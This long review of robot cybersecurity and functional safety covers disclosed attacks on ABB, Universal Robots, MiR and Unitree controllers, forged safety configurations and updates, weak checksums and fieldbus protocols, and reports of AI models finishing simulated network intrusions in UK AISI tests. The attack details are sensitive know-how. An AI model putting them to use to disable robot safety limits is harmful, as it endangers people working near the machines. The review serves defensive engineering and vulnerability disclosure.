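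The control loops can also extend to operators, management and regulators, as *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) notes in applying STPA to surgical robots. In a factory, an analyst could then identify a manager's production target as a cause of the technician's decision to shorten a field. An attack tree that covers only break-ins would omit this cause. With ordinary STPA-Sec, however, an analyst may overlook the copying of a configuration file from a laptop because it is not a control command. The data-flow extension is meant to help with such cases by also examining how data moves through the system.

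### Security first, or both together

*Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018), from the robot security firm Alias Robotics, argues that security has to come before safety. It defines safety as preventing the robot from harming its environment, and security as preventing the environment from disturbing the robot. A safety assessment can predict how the robot will behave only if nobody can interfere with it. The team found that robots' external networks typically had some protection, while the internal networks between controller, sensors and motors often lacked even a simple identity check. Anyone with physical access might therefore be able to disrupt the robot.

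They also argue that it is unclear who will patch robots already in factories, because cobot makers sell through distributors and integrators, compete on price and want to grow quickly. They compare these companies with the early personal computer industry, which took security seriously only after its weaknesses became obvious.

The paper's argument that safety depends on security is sound, because a safety function cannot be relied on if an outsider can rewrite it. Its evidence on how often robots will be attacked is much weaker, because its industrial cases, beginning with the death of a Ford worker in 1979, are accidents. They show only how badly a robot can hurt someone.

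Putting security first can also create danger. Gleirscher and colleagues give the example of an access rule that blocks data needed for safety. They prefer to let safety and security engineers work separately but meet at agreed points to exchange information and settle conflicts. Each field's usual practice can cause trouble for the other:

- Security engineers patch routinely, but people rarely consider what a patch does to safety.
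- A weakness may become public before a patch exists. The factory must then decide quickly whether to keep the robot running, and few are equipped to judge the risk.
- Detailed logs help to reconstruct an accident or an attack, but logging can slow down a critical function, and an intruder may destroy the logs.

### Whether tampering can create a new hazard

The introduction to CENELEC's draft states that "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards," because the manufacturer has already identified all potential hazards in its risk assessment. By this reasoning, someone who exploits a vulnerability can operate the machine outside its safe parameters or degrade its safety functions, but the risk assessment already includes the resulting hazard. CENELEC circulated the draft for comment until February 2026 and warned that the text could change.

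This works well for an arm bolted to the floor, because its reach, motors and tool limit what it can do. If the assessor has considered the arm and its tool striking or crushing someone anywhere within reach, an intruder can hardly cause anything worse. The assessor must have assumed the highest speed the motors can reach, though, rather than the stored limit.

The premise is harder to defend for a mobile robot. Gleirscher and colleagues divide the cause of an accident into a hazard, which belongs to the machine, and a condition in its environment. A fixed arm's environment changes little after the integrator assesses it, but a mobile robot's software chooses where it goes, so an intruder can create combinations of hazard and condition that nobody assessed. For instance, a new route could take the robot down a ramp too steep for its brakes, where its protective field would be too short even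 though nobody had changed it.

An intruder could also direct the robot at a particular person. This would require disabling the protective fields as well as changing the route, because working scanners would still stop the robot. A robot following at 2.0 m/s would take ten seconds to reach a person who starts 4 m ahead and walks away at 1.6 m/s. Any risk assessment would already include collision, but engineers choose the performance level partly by how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way. If the robot follows someone, the assumption that they can avoid it no longer holds.

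Humanoids are the most difficult case, because they can pick up a knife, open a valve or start another machine. The assessor would have to consider every object the robot can reach and is strong enough to handle. A very broad hazard definition, such as "the robot may injure someone with an object", could cover all of these, but it does little to help the designer choose a protection.

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes misuse that requires no change to the robot. In one scenario, criminals keep placing boxes in a delivery robot's path until it turns into an alley, where they steal it. In another, a robot carries a bomb back into its warehouse. Neither scenario strictly contradicts CENELEC's sentence, since nobody exploits a weakness in the robot's communications. But an assessment of the robot's own movements would not include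 the bomb as a hazard.

### Cheaper intrusion in 2026

AI made it much easier to break into ordinary company networks during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version was also the first to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, again in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

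AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test, on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
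| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was defending the network during the test. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore overstate what a member of the public could do with the released models, but they show how cheaply anyone with an equally capable model and no safeguards could do the work.

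Real attacks have also increased. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining security testing tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness, described the activity as easy to detect, and considered nearly all of it preventable through good practice. But it warned that attackers could now take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

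That warning matters for robots because some accept commands without checking who sent them, and because prompt patching, a normal part of good practice, is difficult when the manufacturer must approve each update. However, neither AISI's hardest test nor the NCSC's warning concerned robots, and an intruder in an office network still has to reach the machines. In the TU Wien pilot factory, computers, printers and robots originally shared one network. After the tests, the automation company Phoenix Contact divided it into zones so that only certain controllers could send commands to the machines. Steger and colleagues recommend such barriers because a factory often cannot fix the weaknesses in the robot itself.

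According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. An extortionist gains more by halting production than by injuring workers. For people near robots, the most likely result of easier intrusion is therefore probably an unexpected stop, which is dangerous mainly when the robot is clamping someone, carrying a load or balancing on two legs.

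## Laboratory tests on robot controllers

Since 2017, security researchers have tried to take over an industrial arm, several cobots, mobile robots and a humanoid, and each time they found a way into the main controller. The safety controllers' resistance to tampering varied widely between robots. No test put a person beside a tampered robot, so the results show what an intruder could change but not what injuries would follow.

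### An industrial arm behind a fence

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) tested an ABB IRB 140, a six-axis arm that carries up to 6 kg and has to work in a cage. Its main computer plans the movements, and a second computer drives the motors. The operator controls the arm with a teach pendant, a handheld panel with a touchscreen and a joystick. A separate safety board, made mostly of relays and simple circuits, stops the arm in dangerous conditions. Users cannot program this board. The emergency-stop buttons and the key switch for the operating mode connect directly to it.

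The researchers, from Politecnico di Milano and Trend Micro, assumed an intruder who could reach the controller over a network but had no valid password. They found 28 robots from five manufacturers that anyone could reach from the internet, so the assumption is realistic for at least some factories. Flaws in the software gave them full control of the main computer and the pendant. They then prepared three experiments:

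- They halved a control gain, a number that sets how strongly the first joint corrects errors in its position. The arm still followed its program but strayed from a straight line by a little less than 2 mm. That could ruin a workpiece, yet someone standing beside the arm would not notice it.
- They changed the pendant's display to show manual mode with the motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. A worker who believed the display might walk up to the arm just as an intruder started a program.
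- They loaded false calibration data, which the controller uses to correct its position readings, in order to drive the joints past their mechanical limits. They did not start the arm, because they had no permission for experiments with unpredictable outcomes. A technician who normally operated it confirmed that the effect would have been destructive.

ABB confirmed the flaws and patched or mitigated all of them, but it disputed the danger to people. *Rogue Robots*, a longer account of the same research by Maggi, Quarta and colleagues, includes ABB's reply of May 2017. ABB said that the mode shown on the pendant's screen is for information only and is not part of the safety system. It added that regulations require guarding around the arm, so anyone who enters the guarded space in automatic mode triggers a protective stop, whatever the screen shows.

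Maggi and colleagues answered that some factories do not follow the regulations, and that their own installation had not complied either. They cited a survey in which 60% of respondents had customised their robots' safety measures. This is weak evidence because only 20 people answered, and some of the customised measures were extra sensors for tracking people, which may have made the robots safer. Still, ABB's argument depends on the fence and its interlock. If someone has defeated the interlock, a worker may have to rely mainly on the screen and the key switch. An intruder on the network cannot turn the key, so a worker who checks the switch can find out that the screen is wrong.

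The team tested one robot model with standard equipment and did not report defeating the safety board or raising a speed limit. It also had no access to ABB's YuMi, a collaborative robot that works without a fence and has no physical mode switch. Based on the YuMi's pendant software, a program might be able to change the operating mode by itself, which would be far more dangerous than a false display on a caged arm.

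### Which attacks endanger people

The team sorted attacks on robots into five classes. *Rogue Robots* gives one main effect for each, while the academic paper counts all five as violations of safety. The last column of the table explains how each could affect someone nearby.

| Class of attack | Main effect in *Rogue Robots* | Possible danger to a person nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the control loop | Defective products | A joint overshoots, or the arm presses harder than its limits allow |
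| Tampering with calibration | Damage to the robot | A joint moves erratically when the arm starts |
| Tampering with the production program | Defective products | The arm takes a path that the person does not expect |
| Altering the state the user sees | Operator injuries | The person approaches an arm that seems to be off |
| Altering the robot's actual state | Operator injuries | The arm changes to automatic mode while the person is beside it |

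When a working fence surrounds the robot, only the last two classes directly endanger people, because both can lead someone to approach an arm that is about to move. Behind the fence, the first three mostly spoil products or damage the arm, although a badly welded car could later injure its driver.

All five classes of attack can cause harm when the robot has no fence. The first class, changes to control-loop values, includes direct changes to safety parameters, because Quarta and colleagues count manual-mode speed limits and brake settings among those values. Their control-loop experiment produced an error of 2 mm, so they showed that an attacker can change such values but not that the change can hurt anyone.

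### Replacing a cobot's safety limits

In 2017, Lucas Apa of IOActive attacked the safety parameters of the UR3, UR5 and UR10 cobots from Universal Robots, assuming access to their network. Ordinary remote commands could move the joints but not change any safety setting. But by combining six flaws, he gained full control of the control computer and replaced the safety configuration.

The new configuration overrode the general limits, the limits for each joint, the safety planes and the assignment of the safety inputs. This disabled the planes, the emergency buttons and the sensors. After a restart, Apa could move the arm remotely at a speed and acceleration he chose, and IOActive's video shows it swinging wildly.

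The displayed checksum still matched the original, so a technician who compared the screen with the note on the hardware would have found nothing wrong. A checksum is so short that many configurations produce the same one, and someone who knows how the robot calculates it can construct a false configuration that matches the original checksum. A digital signature would prevent this forgery, because the intruder would need a secret key to produce a valid one.

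Apa ran the demonstration on the manufacturer's simulator, using the core control program from a real robot's software. The demonstration is good evidence that this program accepted the false configuration. But a simulator has no brakes, motors or wired emergency stop, so the demonstration cannot show how a real arm's safety electronics would have responded to the new values.

IOActive had told the manufacturers about the flaws in January 2017. Rethink Robotics, another cobot maker, fixed those in its products in February, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*. When IOActive (2017) published the details in August, the latest Universal Robots software it had examined, a version from May, still had all the issues.

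Universal Robots was slow to fix such flaws. In 2018 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Universal Robots Robot Controllers* that a later version still ran programs from anyone who could reach certain network ports. The advisory listed no patch, and the company advised restricting access to the robot and its network. Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest because it sells robot security, says it reported more flaws in 2019 and received only vague answers.

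Universal Robots has since made remote access harder. In *Cobots vs. Hackers* (Dodds, 2026), Martin Olesen, the company's head of software product management, described network services that are off by default and encrypted remote connections that check who is connecting. PolyScope X, the company's newest operating software, also separates the operating system from the robot application, so it can deliver security patches without disturbing robot programs. The company plans to complete a certification for PolyScope X by 2027 that includes user authentication, role-based permissions and audit logs. *Universal Robots Embeds New Accessibility Features, Cybersecurity Platforms* (Mattalian, 2026) reported in November that the company was also building security features into its seventh generation of robots.

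These measures make it harder to reach the safety configuration. Olesen did not say whether the company had also changed the checksum. For older robots, he recommended using a separate network behind a hardware firewall and restricting access to the pendant and USB ports. Their protection therefore depends largely on the factory where they are used.

### Removing a cobot's passwords

*Security Analysis of Software Updates for Industrial Robots* (Chan, Chow and Tang, 2022) examined how a Universal Robots UR3 checks its software updates. It assumed that the attacker could use the cobot's touchscreen, which a firewall does not protect. One attack method worked even with the USB and network ports blocked.

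The UR3 has one password for its system settings and another for its safety settings. The manufacturer encrypted the update files, but every version that the team decompiled, from 3.5.4 to 3.14.3, contained the same key. Anyone who extracted it could forge an update that the robot would accept. When the team used such an update to delete the stored passwords, all the restrictions disappeared, and anyone at the screen could change the safety settings.

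A false update can also carry a higher version number than the official software. Since the UR3 does not allow downgrades, its owner cannot go back to the official version. Chan and colleagues expected a carefully written update to leave few or no traces, because the robot's logs do not record this kind of script.

They developed the attacks on a simulator and verified the results on a real UR3 with older software (versions 3.5.1 and 3.5.4). The test on a real robot gives their study an advantage over IOActive's demonstration, but they did not report moving the arm with altered limits. Removing the passwords leaves the checksum working, so the checksum would still reveal a raised speed limit. An intruder would have to combine this attack with IOActive's forgery to hide the change.

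Chan and colleagues reported that Universal Robots did not respond. They recommended that the manufacturer sign its updates and that factories lock the USB ports and the touchscreen until a user has logged in.

### A safety controller with a default password

The safety controller was the weak point in mobile robots from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software* records that Victor Mayoral Vilches of Alias Robotics reported a series of flaws in the robots to the US authorities. Two of the flaws, both catalogued in 2020, had very different consequences for people nearby.

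The first vulnerability was the default accounts for the robot's web interface. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network who knew the default passwords could take control of the robot, put it out of service or copy its data. The safety PLC's emergency stop still worked, according to *PSA-003* (2021) by Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). MiR advised customers to change the passwords or delete the accounts.

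The second flaw was a default password on the safety PLC. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-007* (2021) states that an intruder on the robot's internal network could use this password to manipulate the PLC and disable the emergency stop function. Another flaw gave access to that network through the robot's Wi-Fi.

According to *CVE-2020-10276*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the disabled function includes stopping when an object is too close. This is the most important protection for a person in an aisle, because such a heavy vehicle has to stop before contact. Navigation would still work normally, so staff might notice nothing until the robot failed to stop for someone. An intruder could also change the laser scanners' configuration.

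Since June 2020, MiR has given each new robot a unique PLC password, supplied on a printed sheet. Owners of older robots have to change the password themselves, and any robot whose owner has not done so still has the original weakness. Alias Robotics' *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs* accuses MiR of disregarding critical flaws that other parties reported in 2019.

MiR's advisories describe what an intruder could do but do not report a trial in which a robot drove into an obstacle. They are still unusually strong evidence because the manufacturer itself acknowledges that someone could have disabled its safety function.

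### Flaws found in 2026

Universal Robots disclosed two problems in PolyScope 5, the operating software for many of its current cobots. It found one during its own tests and described it in March in its *Safety Notice* (2026). In versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, some network services kept running although the screen showed them as disabled. Some also accepted remote commands while a person was controlling the arm from the pendant, when the robot should have rejected all such commands.

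This becomes dangerous only if someone has opened network ports that are closed by default and an outside party connects and moves the arm while the operator is within reach. The company considered that unlikely and knew of no cases, but warned that it could cause serious injury or death.

Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty found the other problem. According to Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (May 2026), if the user had enabled a certain network service, an intruder who could reach it could run commands on the control computer without logging in. The advisory rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 but did not say whether the safety limits would withstand such a takeover. Version 5.25.1 fixes both problems.

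Intruders can also get into a humanoid without a factory network. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that an attacker needs access to a nearby network to exploit one flaw and must start within Bluetooth range to exploit the other. Each flaw gives the attacker full control of the robot's locomotion computer.

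The Bluetooth attack originally worked with any valid Unitree account, because the company's cloud service did not check whether the account's owner owned the robot. Unitree corrected this in July. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or must already have its key. As of 28 August, no firmware version had been confirmed to fix either flaw.

Laflamme also tested whether the attack could spread between robots, but only with two of them in one room. The report shows that an intruder could control the locomotion computer. It does not describe any dangerous movement or establish what the robot could then do to a person.

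### Whether independent safety functions hold

Manufacturers reply that taking over the main controller is not enough to make a robot dangerous. Olesen told Dodds that independent safety functions are designed to keep a cobot's protective stops, speed limits and force limits working even if the main controller is compromised. He saw no current reason to fear that hackers could make cobots strike workers. But in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Mens described the control box as a general-purpose Linux computer and warned that complete control of a cobot may endanger people.

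The tests support each side for different robots:

| Robot | Separate safety controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ABB IRB 140 | Yes, a hardwired board | The researchers falsified the display but did not report defeating the board |
| Universal Robots cobots | Yes, according to the company | IOActive replaced the safety limits on a simulator |
| MiR robots, web interface flaw | Yes, a safety PLC | The emergency stop still worked |
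| MiR robots, default PLC password | Yes, the same PLC | An intruder could disable the emergency stop |
| Unitree G1 EDU | Not established | The published findings cover only the locomotion computer |

The reply is correct if an intruder in the main controller can change neither the safety controller's program nor the values it enforces. ABB's board meets the first condition because users cannot program it. The reply is also correct for the flaw in MiR's web interface. An intruder could use the flaw to send the robot to the wrong place, but the robot would still stop for a person on the way.

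A separate safety controller does not protect a robot's safety limits if it accepts new instructions from an intruder. On older MiR robots, an intruder could send those instructions using a password from the manual. IOActive's demonstration points to a less obvious weakness, in which a separate safety controller receives its limits from a file that an intruder in the main controller can rewrite.

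That demonstration does not refute Olesen, since it used a simulator and software from 2017, and he was describing the cobots of 2026. But he offered no test results. To settle the question for a particular model, testers would have to take full control of a real arm's main computer and then try to change the arm's safety limits.

Even when safety limits stay in force, they may not protect everyone. The March safety notice warns of serious injury from an unexpected movement, and does not suggest that the arm would have to exceed a speed or force limit to cause it. A technician with a pendant may be leaning over the arm, and a speed chosen for contact with the chest is too high for contact with the head. ABB's reply has a similar gap, because ABB assumes that the factory has built the fence and kept the interlock working.

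The reply cannot be assessed for the G1 EDU until someone finds out whether the robot has a separate safety controller. A separate controller would not be enough by itself, because stopping without a fall might depend on the locomotion computer that the intruder had taken over.

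## Designing and testing controllers that resist tampering

A well-protected controller puts several different barriers between an intruder and the robot's movements, because any one of them may fail. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Connected Industrial Robotics*, an article from the American research institute SwRI, calls this defence in depth and adds that robot systems typically rely on their outer barrier and often neglect the rest.

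### Raising a limit from 250 to 1,500 mm/s

Suppose an intruder wants to raise the speed limit of an imaginary robot arm from 250 to 1,500 mm/s. The arm combines protections from several products and proposals. In the contact model, a 15 kg robot moving at the higher speed would hit a person's chest with 783 N instead of 130 N.

The intruder starts on an office computer. A firewall separates the office from the robot's network and lets only production data through, so a message with a new speed limit never reaches the robot. Olesen of Universal Robots told Dodds that dividing networks like this is the most effective control. It also depends on locked doors, and ODVA's *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols*, a 2026 paper by four industrial network organisations, warns that access to an isolated network becomes harder to control as the network grows. In this case, the intruder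 gets round the firewall by infecting a laptop that a technician later plugs into the robot.

A robot's controller can require someone to log in with an account that has the right to change safety settings before it accepts a new limit from a laptop. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a summary of the draft standard EN 50742, gives motor speed limits as an example of values that need strong authentication. An intruder can still get past the login by waiting for a technician to log in and then using the open session.

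The safety controller also has a key switch and accepts new settings only while the key is turned. Nobody can turn the key over a network, but a technician may leave it in the lock. A spring-loaded enabling switch avoids that problem because someone has to hold it. An intruder can still wait until the technician holds the switch to load the data for a new tool, and add a new speed limit to the same file.

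The file needs a digital signature from the engineer who approved it. The engineer's secret key is on a smart card that the laptop cannot read, so the intruder cannot sign the altered file, and the controller rejects it because it no longer matches its original signature. To get past this check, the intruder would have to alter the file before the engineer signs it and hope that nobody reads it closely.

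If that works, the safety controller's two processors will not detect the change by comparing their copies of the limit, because both received the same signed file. A ceiling of, for example, 1,000 mm/s for this model of arm, stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, would help more.

Without such a ceiling, the technician is the last check on a changed value. The teach pendant shows the old value beside the new one and prompts the technician to confirm the change. A jump from 250 to 1,500 is easy to notice. The safety controller has to produce this display, because an intruder in the main controller could falsify anything displayed from there, as researchers did on ABB's arm.

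An intruder might instead try to replace the program that enforces the limit. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. At each start, permanent code checks the signature of the first program, which then checks the next one. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the controller also keeps a counter that can only go up. It rejects any software whose version number is lower than the counter.

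Controllers should also reject outdated configurations, even if their signatures are valid. An engineer may have signed a limit of 1,500 mm/s two years ago, when the arm stood behind a fence. The signed data should therefore include a version number, so that the controller can recognize an old file, and the robot's serial number, so that nobody can load another robot's settings.

These barriers do little against an authorised engineer who wants the higher limit. The controller can require a second person's signature and log every change. According to IBF Solutions, the draft standard requires logs that third parties can read, and accepts physical evidence such as a broken seal where digital logging is not reasonably possible. The robot should also send each entry to another computer immediately, because an intruder may delete the local copy.

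The controller can leave the motors off if a check fails before they start, but if a check fails while the robot is moving, the controller has to stop the robot safely, which is harder.

### Why a checksum is not a signature

A very simple checksum is the remainder after division by a fixed number. For a speed limit of 250 mm/s, dividing by 97 leaves 56, so the controller stores 56 beside the limit. If a memory fault turns 250 into 1,500, the remainder becomes 45 and the controller detects the mismatch. An intruder who knows the method can pass this check by storing 45 along with 1,500. Even if a technician has noted the original 56 for comparison, the intruder can choose a limit of 1,511 mm/s, which also leaves 56. IOActive's forged cobot configuration exploited the same weakness.

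Safety controllers use better checksums, such as cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs), which are the remainders of a more elaborate division. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) gives the usual criterion that a good r-bit CRC misses an error with a probability of at most 2⁻ʳ, which is one in 4,294,967,296 for 32 bits.

The CRC does not protect against an intruder. A computer that tried a million altered files per second would need about 72 minutes on average to find one with the same CRC as the original. Anyone who knows the method can skip this search and calculate which bits to adjust.

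A cryptographic hash is a longer checksum, often of 256 bits, designed so that nobody can find a second file with the same value. A technician who compared the hash with a value noted earlier would detect the forgery. But anyone can compute the hash of an altered file, so a hash stored beside the settings protects no better than a CRC against someone who can rewrite both the settings and the hash.

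The engineer's smart card computes a signature from the parameter file's hash and a secret key, and the controller checks it with the matching public key. An intruder who takes the controller apart finds only the public key, which cannot produce signatures.

For short, frequent messages, designers usually prefer a message authentication code (MAC), which uses one secret key shared by the sender and receiver. It is faster to compute, but anyone who extracts the key from either device can forge messages.

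IBF Solutions lists both checksums and digital signatures as cryptographic ways to detect manipulation, which is misleading for a checksum without a secret key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved the file, but the approved value may still be wrong.

### Safety fieldbuses

A safety scanner's signals often share a network, called a fieldbus, with ordinary production data. The safety messages use special protocols, commonly PROFIsafe, CIP Safety or FSoE (Fail Safe over EtherCAT).

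All three treat the network as a "black channel", which means they don't depend on its reliability but check each message at the receiving end. According to RT-RK's *Enabling Functional Safety Over Standard Industrial Networks*, the usual additions to a message are a sequence number, a connection identifier, a time stamp and a CRC. A watchdog timer triggers a stop if no valid message arrives in time.

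FSoE protects every two bytes of safety data with a two-byte CRC, according to acontis' *Safety with FSoE (FailSafe over EtherCAT)*. A CRC of that length could by itself miss one random error in 65,536, so the protocol also relies on its other checks. Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety* notes that every device on the network separately checks a CRC for the whole frame.

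None of these checks depends on a secret, so an intruder on the network can read the current sequence number, add one and compute a correct CRC for a false message. Åkerberg (2009), in *On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control*, investigated attacks on PROFIsafe and the PROFINET network beneath it, and showed that an attacker could take control of safety-critical devices. He found that process plants had only firewalls to protect safety messages from sabotage.

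ODVA's *CIP Safety* states that ordinary devices cannot pose as safety devices because only safety controllers and field devices contain the protocol. This prevents mix-ups, but an intruder could program the protocol into a laptop. The protocol can also restrict which device may change a safety configuration, but without cryptographic proof of identity, an intruder may be able to imitate the authorized device.

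CIP Security, a separate addition, provides this proof. According to ODVA's *Overview of CIP Security* (2023), devices identify themselves with certificates or shared keys, and a keyed code protects each message. Users can have individual accounts and roles, whereas under the older protocol anyone who could connect had the highest level of access a device offered. None of the five security profiles provided an audit record of changes, and the specification leaves the factory to control physical access. Protected and unprotected devices can also share a network, so an old scanner may remain the weak point.

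Encryption alone is not enough to protect against tampering. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted value. An intruder who knows that the value is 250 can flip one bit to make it 1,274, then correct the encrypted CRC to match. A MAC would reveal the change.

*On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) points out that cryptography can also invalidate the calculations behind the safety checks. Safety engineers normally assume that interference damages a small share of the bits. With many ciphers, one damaged bit scrambles a whole block during decryption, so each bit in the block is as likely to be wrong as right. The CRC must still detect errors reliably under those conditions. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) describes a device that uses a MAC against manipulation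 and a CRC against random errors.

Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured the cost of these protections on a chain from a wireless sensor to a PLC. They compared the safety protocol without cryptography with the same protocol at increasing levels of protection:

| Part of the chain | Mean delay, safety protocol only | Mean delay, highest security tested | Longest delay, highest security tested |
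|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor link | 1.50 ms | 1.86 ms | 2.90 ms |
| Ethernet to the PLC | 4.29 ms | 4.12 ms | 9.80 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 to the PLC | 5.47 ms | 5.45 ms | 76.81 ms |
| Private 5G to the PLC | 27.02 ms | 30.88 ms | 59.44 ms |

The largest average increase was 3.86 ms, on 5G. A robot and a person approaching each other at 2.6 m/s cover 10 mm in that time. The extra message length mattered more. Adding the safety protocol had already cut the number of sensors per radio track from eight to four, and a four-byte MAC cut it to two.

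Those four bytes are the same length as a 32-bit CRC, but an intruder without the key can only guess them. At one attempt every 50 ms, a correct guess would take almost seven years on average, and the false messages would normally trigger a stop long before then.

The choice of network affected the longest delays much more than cryptography did. A 65 ms watchdog on the link to the PLC would not have tripped in any of the 5G tests, but would have stopped the robot on Wi-Fi at every security level. Beuster and colleagues measured 10,000 cycles per configuration. A robot that sends a message every 50 ms completes 10,000 cycles in about eight minutes, so the longest delay over a year could be considerably longer than those measured.

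### Access control in ROS 2

ROS 2 is a widely used software framework for robots. A robot that uses it runs many small programs, called nodes, which exchange messages on named topics. One topic may carry camera images and another the commanded speed. Without access control, any program that can reach the network can publish a speed command.

Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, describes the security features of DDS, the messaging system beneath ROS 2. Each process receives a certificate and a signed file that lists the topics it may read or write. A camera process could then publish images but not speed commands, and editing the file would invalidate its signature.

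These features are off by default. Even after a user turns them on, the default "permissive" mode starts a process without protection if its security files are missing. ROS 2 also did not use the DDS function for logging security events when Fazzari's text was last revised in 2020.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a review, reports three design flaws that Deng and colleagues found in 2022. One lets a node keep its access after the owner revokes its certificate, so an integrator's old laptop might still command the robot. The review also found that many systems are only partly configured, although their developers believe they are secure.

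Strict settings do work against outsiders. Mejía, Cervera and Marín (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, protected a four-legged Unitree Go2 Pro with ROS 2 security and a separate network. An attacker on the external Wi-Fi without valid credentials tried to send motion commands, read topics and connect directly to the robot. Every attempt failed, and the robot did not move. The researchers did not test an attacker who had taken over an authorised program. The protections raised mean processor use on the onboard computer from 31% to 40% and peak use from 65% to 89%, which leaves little room for additional tasks.

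Security also adds delay. Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, connected two computers by cable and found that DDS security almost doubled the delay in some cases. The added delay grew with message size, and was smaller with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the whole connection. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) tested DDS in a medical system and found added delay mainly in small messages, most clearly at 32 bytes. Because the results differ, a designer has to measure the delay on the actual robot.

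Even a large increase in delay may be tolerable. If an unprotected message takes 1 ms and security quadruples the delay, a person and robot approaching each other at 2.6 m/s get about 8 mm closer in the extra 3 ms. A VPN cannot replace DDS security because it does not control which programs may publish speed commands. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) points out that a VPN's encryption and routing can also add delay. These measurements do not apply to Zenoh, an alternative to DDS that ROS 2 has officially supported since 2025 and that *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) covers.

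ROS 2 normally runs on the main controller. Securing it makes unexpected movements within the limits less likely, but the limits themselves still depend on the safety controller.

### Limits that software cannot lift

Some protections work no matter what values an intruder stores. The contact model gives a rough estimate of their effect on a 15 kg robot that someone has sped up to 1.5 m/s.

| Built-in limit | Effect after tampering | Cost in usefulness |
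|---|---|---|
| Low moving mass (5 kg instead of 15 kg) | Force on the chest falls from 783 to 500 N | The arm can carry only light loads and is usually less rigid |
| Padding with the stiffness of the chest (25 N/mm) | Force falls from 783 to 554 N on the chest, and from 1,072 to 405 N on the forehead | The arm is bulkier, and padding cannot cover a working blade |
| Drive that slips at 100 N·m | An arm turning about a vertical axis can press with at most 125 N at a reach of 0.8 m | The arm accelerates more slowly, and similar limits on lifting joints reduce the payload |
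| Mechanical stop on a joint | The arm cannot enter the blocked area | The arm loses reach, and someone has to move the stop for a new job |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | The button works even if an intruder controls the software | Someone has to reach the button, and every press interrupts production |

Padding works best on hard parts of the body. On the forehead, the pad provides almost all the give, so it reduces the force by more than 60%. The pad must be thick enough not to bottom out, since it compresses by 16 mm at 405 N.

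A slipping drive limits how hard the arm can keep pressing, but it does little to reduce the initial blow, because the arm is already moving. The force it allows also depends on reach, and at 0.4 m the same drive can press with 250 N.

Even a light, padded arm moving at 1.5 m/s would hit the chest with 354 N, above the 280 N limit. If its gears kept it from exceeding 1.1 m/s, it would stay within the chest limit whatever speed setting someone stored. It could still hit a forehead with 246 N, nearly twice the forehead limit, and it would be slow even when nobody was nearby. Mechanical limits like this therefore make tampering less harmful, but the arm would still need a safety controller.

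An emergency stop works only if someone presses it in time. An arm moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 m while a person takes one second to react. A person beside a mobile robot's route cannot press a button on the vehicle while it is still approaching. A wireless button solves that problem, but its signal needs cryptographic protection that a wired signal does not.

### When protection gets in the way

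Engineers assess a particular version of a safety controller's software, so a security patch can invalidate their assessment. Rockwell Automation's *Firmware Upgrade Guidelines for Safety Controllers* explains that IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety, requires an impact analysis before an upgrade. Rockwell certifies every release for its safety controllers, but owners still have to consider how the new version affects their particular installation. Technicians can't update a controller while its safety lock is on, so they have to remove this protection against tampering before they install a security patch.

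Security certificates also cover only specific firmware versions. PLCnext Technology's *IEC 62443-4-2 compliance list* gives 2024.0 as the certified version. Version 2025.0 is available but not certified, and the next certificate is to cover 2026.0. An owner may therefore have to choose between a certified version and a newer one with more security fixes.

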